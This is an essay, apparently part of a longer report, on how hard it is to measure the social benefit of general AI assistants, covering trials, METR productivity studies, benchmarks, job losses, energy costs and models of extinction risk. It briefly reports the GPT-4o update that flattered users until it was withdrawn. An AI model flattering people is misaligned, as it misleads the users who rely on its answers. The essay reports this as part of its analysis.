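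Schoolwork is one of the most likely places to find a trap, because schools rank students against each other. Job applications are probably similar, since a well-written letter is worth less when every applicant has one. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't benefit at other patients' expense. Researchers could fairly easily find out how much of the $172 billion depends on competition by asking one group how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and another group how much they would have to be paid if their classmates or colleagues gave it up too.

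### Trials in which AI helped

Several trials have compared AI with no AI, some with very good results. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points among depressed people who used it and 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. The effect is large, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can make any treatment look better. Clinical experts helped write the conversations used to train Therabot, and staff monitored its messages.

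In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues offered randomly chosen secondary school students six weeks of after-school sessions with an ordinary chatbot and a teacher to guide them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations. In those units, the gain is slightly larger than the fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The other students had no after-school sessions, so the extra hours and the teacher may explain some of the gain.

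The experiment that the American parents heard about tested two versions of the same AI model on nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Bastani and colleagues gave some students an unrestricted chatbot and others a tutor that offered hints instead of answers. Both groups did better on practice problems while they had the AI. On a maths test without it, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the tutor did little or no such harm. The harm therefore came from the chatbot's design, but a teenager with homework due tomorrow has good reason to choose the harmful version because it gives answers.

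Some results are less favourable, even for carefully designed tools. In a university course studied by Rojas (2025), students in a section with structured access to AI rated the course higher than students in the other section did, but they did no better in the exams. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily acted on a chatbot's personal advice, but that doing so did not improve their well-being.

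Most of these successes came from tools that experts had designed or supervised for a particular purpose, so they are strong evidence that AI can do people good but much weaker evidence that the products people choose for themselves already do. A company that wanted to show that its own chatbot benefits users could offer free subscriptions to a random selection of people who were about to sign up, then compare their health, grades or mood a few months later with those of the people who weren't offered one.

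### How soon people find out

Those who trust users' choices can reply that people notice when a product is bad for them and leave. The GPT-4o update is a fair example. Users mocked its flattery in public, and OpenAI withdrew the model four days after starting to release it. A test that lasted months might have favoured the older version, which is why OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But users also complained when a later model was less warm than GPT-4o, so a preference for this style does not always fade with time.

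The correction took much longer at Character.AI, a company that lets people chat with AI companions. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. Families then sued over the deaths of underage users, and the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the collapse, and a bankruptcy auction is a poor guide to what a healthy business would sell for. Still, the market lowered its valuation of the company only after children had died and their parents had sued. For years before that, Character.AI had looked like a success by its valuation and its number of devoted users.

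## Why the social benefit of a general system is hard to measure

Someone who distrusts valuations and user devotion as measures of benefit could try to measure it directly, as medical researchers do with a vaccine. They give 20,000 people the vaccine and another 20,000 a placebo, then count how many in each group catch the disease. If 100 people in the placebo group catch it and only 10 in the vaccine group do, the vaccine prevents 90% of cases. The researchers also watch for side effects, but they know before the trial starts which disease the vaccine is meant to prevent.

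People use a general assistant for thousands of different purposes. In one family, a daughter might ask it for help with her chemistry homework, her father might send it a photograph of a mole, and her widowed grandfather might talk to it most evenings for company. It may well help all three, but measuring how much it helps them is far harder than testing a vaccine.

### Choosing what to count

A researcher could measure the benefit to the daughter by tonight's homework mark, her exam result in June, or whether she still likes chemistry in two years, and the choice of measure can determine the result. In the Turkish school experiment, the unrestricted chatbot would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the practice problems.

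The father benefits if he sees a doctor in time about a dangerous mole, but a researcher should also count needless appointments and worry over harmless ones. The grandfather may feel less lonely but also see less of his friends.

Some of the largest effects of a general system may come from rare uses, which a study of only the most common ones would miss. If one conversation in 10,000 involves someone who is thinking about suicide, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. Researchers can search for such conversations, but only if they have already thought of the danger.

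### Nobody left to compare with

A vaccine trial can measure the vaccine's effect because half of the participants don't get it. A similar comparison is hard to make for a general assistant because nearly everyone with an internet connection can already use one. Families that still avoid AI are a poor comparison group because they probably differ from other families in age, income and schooling. AI also affects people who never use it. For example, a student who doesn't use a chatbot may get different homework because her classmates use one.

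METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that people can be badly wrong when asked how much AI helps them, although asking is much easier than measuring the effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

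| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers finished the trial believing that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down. They believed that a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took them 80 minutes with it. The trial had so few participants that its measurement is imprecise, and the true figure could be from about 102 to 139 minutes, but even the low end is far above 80.

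Becker and colleagues relied on the developers' own reports of how long each task took, which people can apparently give fairly accurately. The developers went wrong in estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. Answering a survey question about whether AI saves time requires the same estimate. Similarly, the grandfather can say how lonely he feels tonight, but not how lonely he would feel if he had joined a card club instead.

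The result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on code they knew very well and in projects with strict standards.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect or a small slowdown. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

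Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if participants hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers find a saving of 5%.

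But 66% might overstate what AI is worth to her, since she might not have done the long tasks without it. For this reason, METR later asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed (METR, 2026). Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an elaborate dashboard that the project doesn't need.

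Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Sharing out the credit

An AI assistant tells a father to have his mole checked, and a doctor finds a melanoma and removes it in time. If he would have died without the assistant's advice, and would also have died without the doctor, then each of them saved a life. Adding up their contributions gives two lives saved, when only one person was saved.

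The opposite problem arises if he asked two rival assistants and both gave the same advice. Removing only one would have changed nothing, so neither gets any credit, even though he would have died if both had been removed.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule that avoids both errors. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one the average of what it adds on arrival. The assistant and the doctor each add nothing if they arrive first and one life if they arrive second, so each gets half a life. With two assistants, the first to arrive adds one life and the second adds nothing, so again each gets half. (This takes the doctor for granted.)

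Shapley's rule makes the shares of credit add up to the number of lives saved, but it gives credit for half a life both to a doctor the father couldn't do without and to an assistant he could easily have replaced. A company that claims to have saved lives should therefore say whether it means its share of the credit or the number of people who would have died without its product. The second number may be much smaller in a market with several good assistants.

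Dividing the credit is difficult even inside one company with one fairly clear goal. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

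A more promising approach is to compare products with each other. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), two researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make the same program run faster. After about 4.4 hours, people with Fable 5 had matched what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, which should make people more willing to take part. The result shows what the newer model adds to one that people could have used instead, which is closer to what we need to know when judging a single product, though it doesn't show how much AI helps overall.

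### Adding up unlike effects

Suppose researchers have overcome all of these problems and know that, over a year, the assistant lowered the daughter's chemistry exam mark by five points, got her father's melanoma treated six months earlier, and made her grandfather less lonely but cut his visits to friends from two a week to one. It is easy to conclude that this family benefited overall, because hardly anyone would value five exam marks above a father's life.

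The answer is less obvious for a town. Suppose 10,000 students each lose five marks and one person gets earlier treatment for a cancer that doctors would probably have cured anyway. Reasonable people will disagree about whether the town has gained, because the total depends on the weights someone chooses, as it did with the flourishing scores for nurses.

Even perfect weights would not capture effects that appear only in a group. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research papers that had relied on AI. They found that AI increased the impact of the scientists who used it but narrowed the range of subjects studied across science. A trial that gave AI to a few hundred scientists and counted their citations would detect the gain but not the narrowing. Similarly, AI could make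 every essay in the daughter's class a little better while making them all more alike.

### Effects that take longer than a model lasts

The daughter's exam result will be available in June, but it will take another 14 years to find out whether she can work through a hard problem on her own at 30. Nobody will be using the same assistant by then, because AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas a vaccine can stay the same for decades. METR's first trial tested the tools available from February to June 2025, and by August METR needed a new trial. A ten-year study of one model might give a precise answer about a product that had been out of use for nine years.

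Instead of waiting for later results, researchers can use early signs, such as a short monthly test taken without AI. This works only if the early signs still predict the later results, and AI can make them stop doing so. For instance, teachers could once take finished homework as a sign that a student had practised, but now AI may have done the work.

They can also study design features that are likely to outlast any one model. The finding from Turkey that hints are safer than answers, for example, is probably still useful to someone building a tutor on a much better model, though it would be worth checking.

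### Good answers and better outcomes

The Flourishing AI Benchmark and most medical tests of AI score a model's answers instead of tracking what happens to the people who use it. But a good answer helps only if the person asks the right question, understands the reply and acts on it.

In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they would seek help. Some used one of three AI models, and the others used whatever they normally would. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the people who didn't use them.

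The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out details that patients forget to mention. Still, testing only the models' answers would have overstated what people learned from them by about 60 percentage points. Even this study measured decisions about imaginary illnesses rather than effects on people's health.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that a better benchmark can't close this gap. Every benchmark rests on the assumption that higher scores go with better performance in practice, and only evidence from practice can show whether that is true. If it is false, raising the score won't help patients. David Rein, who worked on METR's first trial, told Science News that benchmarks offer reasonable information for comparing models but reveal little about what the models can do in the real world (*As AI advances,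 the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*).

In the family's case, a benchmark could test whether the assistant recognises a melanoma when given a clear photograph and a full description, but not whether the father would take a clear photograph or go to the doctor.

### What developers publish about social impact

Companies report some results under the heading of social impact. In 2023 Solaiman and colleagues proposed a widely used framework for evaluating it, with two levels. The base level covers a system's own properties before anyone puts it to a particular use, in seven categories: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental harm, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The other level covers effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality, work and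 the concentration of power.

For the family, the base level includes whether the assistant understands the grandfather's dialect as well as it understands other people's, and whether it might leak the father's medical details. The other level includes whether the daughter learns any chemistry.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what developers publish in the seven base-level categories. They read 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each source from 0 to 3 in every category, with 0 for reporting nothing and 3 for giving enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

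Part of that gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found most of the outside work by searching for evaluations in each category, so those papers were likely to contain one, but they included developers' reports even if the reports contained none. Even allowing for this, the developers' scores were low, with Google averaging 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, which outsiders can't easily investigate without the company's help.

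Reporting has also got worse in some categories. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. The first figure covers only four models, but scores fell sharply over the whole period. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. Another said companies often ran such evaluations only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or were required by regulators.

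These scores measure only how much detail a report contains, not the quality of the evaluation. Reuel and colleagues also left out the second level of the framework, which covers effects on people and society, because these effects depend on how people use a model. Six of the seven base-level categories concern harms or costs, and the seventh concerns whether a system works equally well for everyone. A company could therefore score 3 in all seven without publishing any evidence that its assistant had helped anyone.

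### Theorems without a price

The social benefit of mathematics is also hard to measure, even though a proof is either right or wrong and everyone in the field knows which problems are famous. Mathematical results have almost no market price. A $1 million prize had been on offer for the Navier–Stokes problem since 2000, but nobody thought the amount reflected what a solution was worth.

AI models can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, acknowledged this and objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. Their declaration describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after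 AI solved one of the biggest open problems.

The medallists argue that a solved problem used to be a reliable sign of better understanding. Anyone who solved a famous problem nearly always had to find new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI company can announce a solution without any of this having happened. The medallists fear that many results that only establish whether a statement is true could leave mathematicians with less reason to find and explain the ideas behind them.

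*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives a small example from before AI could do such work. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide, hoping a younger mathematician would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs as they interpret each other's. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees with the medallists about the companies but says mathematicians have not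 looked after students and ideas very well either.

Nguyen may be right that understanding will follow, but counting solved problems can't test that prediction. Researchers could ask graduate students to explain the main idea of an AI proof two years later, or count how many mathematicians had used its methods to prove something else, and then compare the results with those for human proofs. These measures follow from the medallists' objection, but they would be slow and imperfect, and they wouldn't show what mathematicians would have discovered if they had spent another 20 years on the problem themselves.

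### Seven hours a week and a longer queue

Wider evidence from science shows the same gap between output and purpose. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments.

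The seven hours are what scientists believe they save, and METR's developers also believed they were saving time. Hall notes that the researchers, many of whom work for Google, found the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Among scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced, so someone who saves seven hours might gain about five.

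A growing backlog of untested hypotheses isn't necessarily bad. Imagine a laboratory that comes up with 10 hypotheses a month and can test four. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the laboratory still tests four, and the backlog grows by 16 a month instead of six. The laboratory will make more discoveries if AI helps it choose the best four of the 20, but not if it chooses as it did before.

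The survey can't distinguish between these cases. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so the extra hypotheses may include few of the risky ideas that lead to major discoveries.

Scientists have reasons to use AI even if it does little for science. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2026) argues that research careers reward speed and volume. It cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 22% of those in the United States thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

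OpenAI's data on scientists are more encouraging. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these respondents had signed up for ChatGPT, and their answers were predictions. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages about science, and Liao and colleagues note that speeding up some tasks may do little for progress if other essential tasks are still slow.

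### Experiments that could work

Researchers can still measure a good deal if they study one use at a time rather than seek a single total. One option is to stagger access. A school district with 40 schools could randomly choose 20 to get a new AI tutor in September, compare the two groups' exam results in June, and give the other 20 the tutor the following September. Every school gets the tutor eventually, so fewer should refuse to take part. Comparing whole schools also captures effects on teachers and classmates that comparing pupils in the same class would miss.

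Some pupils will ignore the tutor, and some at the other schools will find a way to use it. Economists have a standard correction for this:

effect of using it = difference in results / difference in the share who use it

Suppose 70% of pupils use the tutor in the first 20 schools and 20% in the others, and average exam scores differ by one point. Dividing that point by the 0.5 difference in use gives an effect of two points for each pupil who used the tutor because the school provided it. This correction assumes that the tutor affects only its users. If it also changes lessons for everyone else, the one-point difference between schools is the safer figure.

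Staggered access works best for new products, because nobody can withhold a chatbot that people already have. In a trial that gave some schools an AI tutor later than others, pupils still waiting for the tutor would use ordinary chatbots, so the trial would measure what the tutor adds beyond ordinary chatbots.

For existing products, researchers can withhold access. METR suggests asking people how much they would want for a month without AI, then taking it away from some of them. To learn about people like the grandfather, researchers could recruit 2,000 regular users, pay a random half to stop for a month, and record how lonely everyone feels and how often they see other people. As in METR's second trial, those who value AI most may refuse. Researchers should record how many people refuse and what payment they wanted, so that they at least know how much the study is missing. They would also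 need to decide whether participants must give up one assistant or all of them.

Another weakness of withdrawal is that it measures the effect of stopping. A smoker usually feels worse in his first month without cigarettes, but that doesn't mean they were good for him. If the grandfather is miserable without his chatbot, it may have been a comfort to him, or he may have lost touch with his friends while he was using it. It would also be wrong to take medical advice away from people who might be ill. For questions like the father's, researchers could instead randomly assign people to two versions of the assistant and compare how many see a doctor when they need to.

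Measuring slow effects requires a panel study, which questions and tests the same people for many years. METR wants to survey its technical workers again, partly to compare the gains they predicted with the gains they later report. A panel study can reveal changes too slow to notice in a month, but it can't easily show what caused them. For example, people who turn to a chatbot for company may already have been growing lonelier.

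Combining a panel with a lottery would largely solve this problem. The school district could keep testing pupils from all 40 schools after the trial ended, without letting them use AI in the tests. The two groups would differ only in one extra year with the tutor, so any lasting effect would probably be small. The district would need to follow thousands of pupils to detect it. But if the girls whose schools got the tutor first were still better at chemistry at 25, the tutor would be the most likely reason.

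## Losses to others, unequal gains and catastrophic risk

An AGI project can make money and please its users while other people lose income, breathe dirtier air or face a small chance of dying in a disaster. For example, a trial of an AI tutor can show that pupils learned more chemistry, but it won't measure the income lost by a woman who used to teach some of them for $40 an hour.

### Whose dollar counts for more

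Economists have a standard way to allow for the fact that $1,000 matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. They multiply each person's gain or loss by an equity weight:

weight = (average income / own income)^η

The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar becomes worth less to people as they get richer. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same, as it does in revenue and consumer surplus. If η is 1, a dollar counts double for someone on half the average income. The British Treasury's guidance on public spending suggests 1.3.

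Suppose a company sells an AI system that answers customers' calls, in a country where the average income is $60,000. The table uses an η of 1.

| Group | Income | Change per person | Total | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 managers and engineers | $120,000 | +$5,000 | +$500,000 | 0.5 | +$250,000 |
| 100 call-centre workers | $30,000 | −$3,000 | −$300,000 | 2 | −$600,000 |
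| All | | | +$200,000 | | −$350,000 |

The system creates $200,000 of value, but the weighted total is a loss of $350,000. With an η of 1.3, the loss would be about $536,000, and any η below about 0.37 would give a gain. Economists can estimate how quickly people's satisfaction from extra money declines as they get richer, but how much to favour the poor is a moral question.

Defenders of the system can reply that the managers and engineers could pay each call-centre worker $3,000 and still keep $2,000 each, so banning the system would waste that money. This is a good reply if somebody actually makes the payment, in which case the weighted total becomes a gain of $100,000. Equity weights are therefore often a better argument for sharing the gains than for blocking the product.

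### Pay, profits and layoffs

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Profits have grown faster than pay, but workers can earn more even as their share shrinks. If national income grows from $100 to $110 while workers' share falls from 50% to 49.6%, their pay rises from $50 to about $54.60.

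AI can't explain the whole decline. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that, on a different official measure, labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. ChatGPT did not exist for most of that time. AI may be adding to the decline now, for instance through chip makers' profits, but the share alone doesn't show by how much.

Layoffs seem easier to attribute, because companies give reasons for them. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026. They also estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that the two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI created a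 net 111,000 jobs. The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies did not fill. The construction figure is an estimate rather than a headcount, and the jobs end when the buildings are finished. People who lose their jobs, such as graphic designers, are also unlikely to retrain as electricians and move to where data centres are being built.

The layoff count could also be too high, since a company in trouble may prefer to blame AI. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers can hardly have fallen that much in five months, so the count depends heavily on when companies announce cuts and how they explain them. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the monthly figures, said that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work.

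Goldman's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, a small number in an economy with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. But the bank expects the worst losses to come later. Its economists found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, and they forecast that AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they are right, low layoffs during an expansion are weak evidence about the eventual total.

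### Young workers

The clearest sign of losses so far is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others.

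If the exposed occupations had kept pace with other occupations, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have 89, which is 19% fewer than 110, the figure that made headlines. About half of that gap comes from growth in other occupations, and the rest from the fall in the exposed ones. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and there is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

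There are good reasons to suspect AI. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use it to automate tasks, and the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Summarizing the results in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that nobody can yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

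Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This could be true even if fewer graduates work in occupations exposed to AI, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works at a hotel reception desk is still employed. She is worse off than she would be as a programmer, but better off than if she had no job.

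Since late 2022, unemployment among people of all ages has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. Kaymak (2026) found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that this is because workers in those occupations take longer to find new jobs. To see how much this matters overall, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, broke down the fall in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half of the fall, and workers in highly exposed occupations who normally have steady jobs accounted for at most about a third. The Dallas Fed likewise found only a slight effect on overall unemployment.

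AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job in fields such as software and customer service, but it has not yet caused mass unemployment. No one knows how much of the 19% gap AI caused, and it would be even harder to divide the blame among OpenAI, Anthropic and the firms that stopped hiring.

### Who can use AI

Many people have neither lost much to AI nor gained much from it, because they can't use it. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North and 14% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of that year, and that the gap had widened slightly in six months.

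The gap in internet access matters to any company that promises to benefit all of humanity, even though AI companies did not cause it. With an η of 1, a $10 gain to a farmer who earns $1,000 a year counts as much as a $1,200 gain to an engineer who earns $120,000. A company that cared about weighted benefit might do better to make its assistant work well in Hausa on a cheap phone than to add another feature for programmers, but it would have a revenue incentive to do the opposite.

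### Pollution and electricity bills

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency, which expected their use to more than double by 2030. The data-centre figure includes ordinary computing such as email and video. Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini assistant in May 2025 took only 0.24 watt-hours, so 50 such requests a day would use as much electricity as a 10-watt bulb does in 72 minutes. Generating video, running agents for hours and training new models all take far more.

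The pollution from generating a data centre's electricity is an externality, but the electricity is not, because the company pays for it. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre runs all year on gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. It uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours and causes about 3.5 million tonnes of emissions. At $190 a tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage, this costs other people about $670 million a year. A data centre of this size costs tens of billions of dollars to build, so a tax equal to the damage would probably affect the owner's choice of power source more than the decision to build.

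Data centres can also raise other people's electricity bills. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to ensure there will be enough power stations. The auction for the year starting in June 2025 cost $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that current and forecast demand from data centres, for AI and everything else, accounted for $9.3 billion of this. That is about $140 per person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

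Much of this money goes to the owners of existing power stations, so an economist who added up dollars would count that part as a transfer, not a loss. Under equity weights, which value a dollar more when it belongs to a poorer person, it is a net loss if a pensioner in Ohio pays it and a wealthy shareholder receives it.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Money could in principle make up for most of these losses, but not for human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a chance of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings a probability δ each year that everyone dies. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

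δ × *v* < *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000. If growth is 10%, a 1% risk makes the left side 6% and society should go ahead, but a 2% risk makes it 12% and society should stop at once. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

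As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods. With a 1% risk, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. Jones uses a common one:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Consumption, *c*, is 1 today, and *ū* is a constant that makes living better than dying. γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*. The function also produces the equity weights above, with η equal to γ.

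If γ is 1, *v* reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and by then the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If γ is 2, *v* reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

The difference is so large because a γ of 2 puts a ceiling on wellbeing. To match a *v* of 6, *ū* has to be 7, and the formula becomes

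*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*

Wellbeing is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people get. They would be betting 6 to win at most 1.

In the second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk it should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
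| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. A bet of 6 to win 1 would justify a risk of one-seventh, about 14%, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half the gain without AI. The risks in the last column are much higher because halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do.

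If γ is 1 or less, the model implies that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. Counting every dollar equally, as people do when they measure success by profit, in effect sets γ to zero.

Jones leaves out some reasons for caution, including that society might be able to wait until safety research had lowered the risk. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many would think extinction far worse. People with different incomes should judge the same gamble differently, since faster growth is worth more to someone who is poor. The model has a single planner who decides for everyone, but in practice a few companies are deciding.

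### A 0.01% chance of killing everyone

Profit looks tiny beside even a very small risk of extinction. Suppose a project has a 0.01% chance of killing all eight billion people alive:

0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths

At $1 million a life, the expected loss is $800 billion, eight times the $100 billion of profit in OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft. That value is low; at the roughly $10 million Jones uses for an American, the loss would be $8 trillion. Even at $1 million a life, $100 billion would cover the expected loss only if the chance of catastrophe were below one in 80,000.

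This result is compatible with that of Jones, whose model accepts a risk of 4.9% when γ is 2. He weighs the risk against gains to everyone, while the calculation above weighs it against one company's profit. If society gained $30 to $50 for every dollar of profit, roughly what Nordhaus found for past technologies, the project would be worth $3 trillion to $5 trillion, which is more than $800 billion but less than $8 trillion. The calculation therefore shows that profit can't justify the risk, but not whether the project's wider benefits could.

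A more basic problem is that the 0.01% is a guess, because no one can measure the chance of human extinction by experiment. The expected loss changes in proportion to that guess. A chance of one in a million would mean an expected loss of $8 billion, which the profit would easily cover. A chance of 1% would mean $80 trillion, most of a year's world output. But leaving the risk out of the accounts means treating it as zero, and Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risks suggests the company does not believe it is zero.

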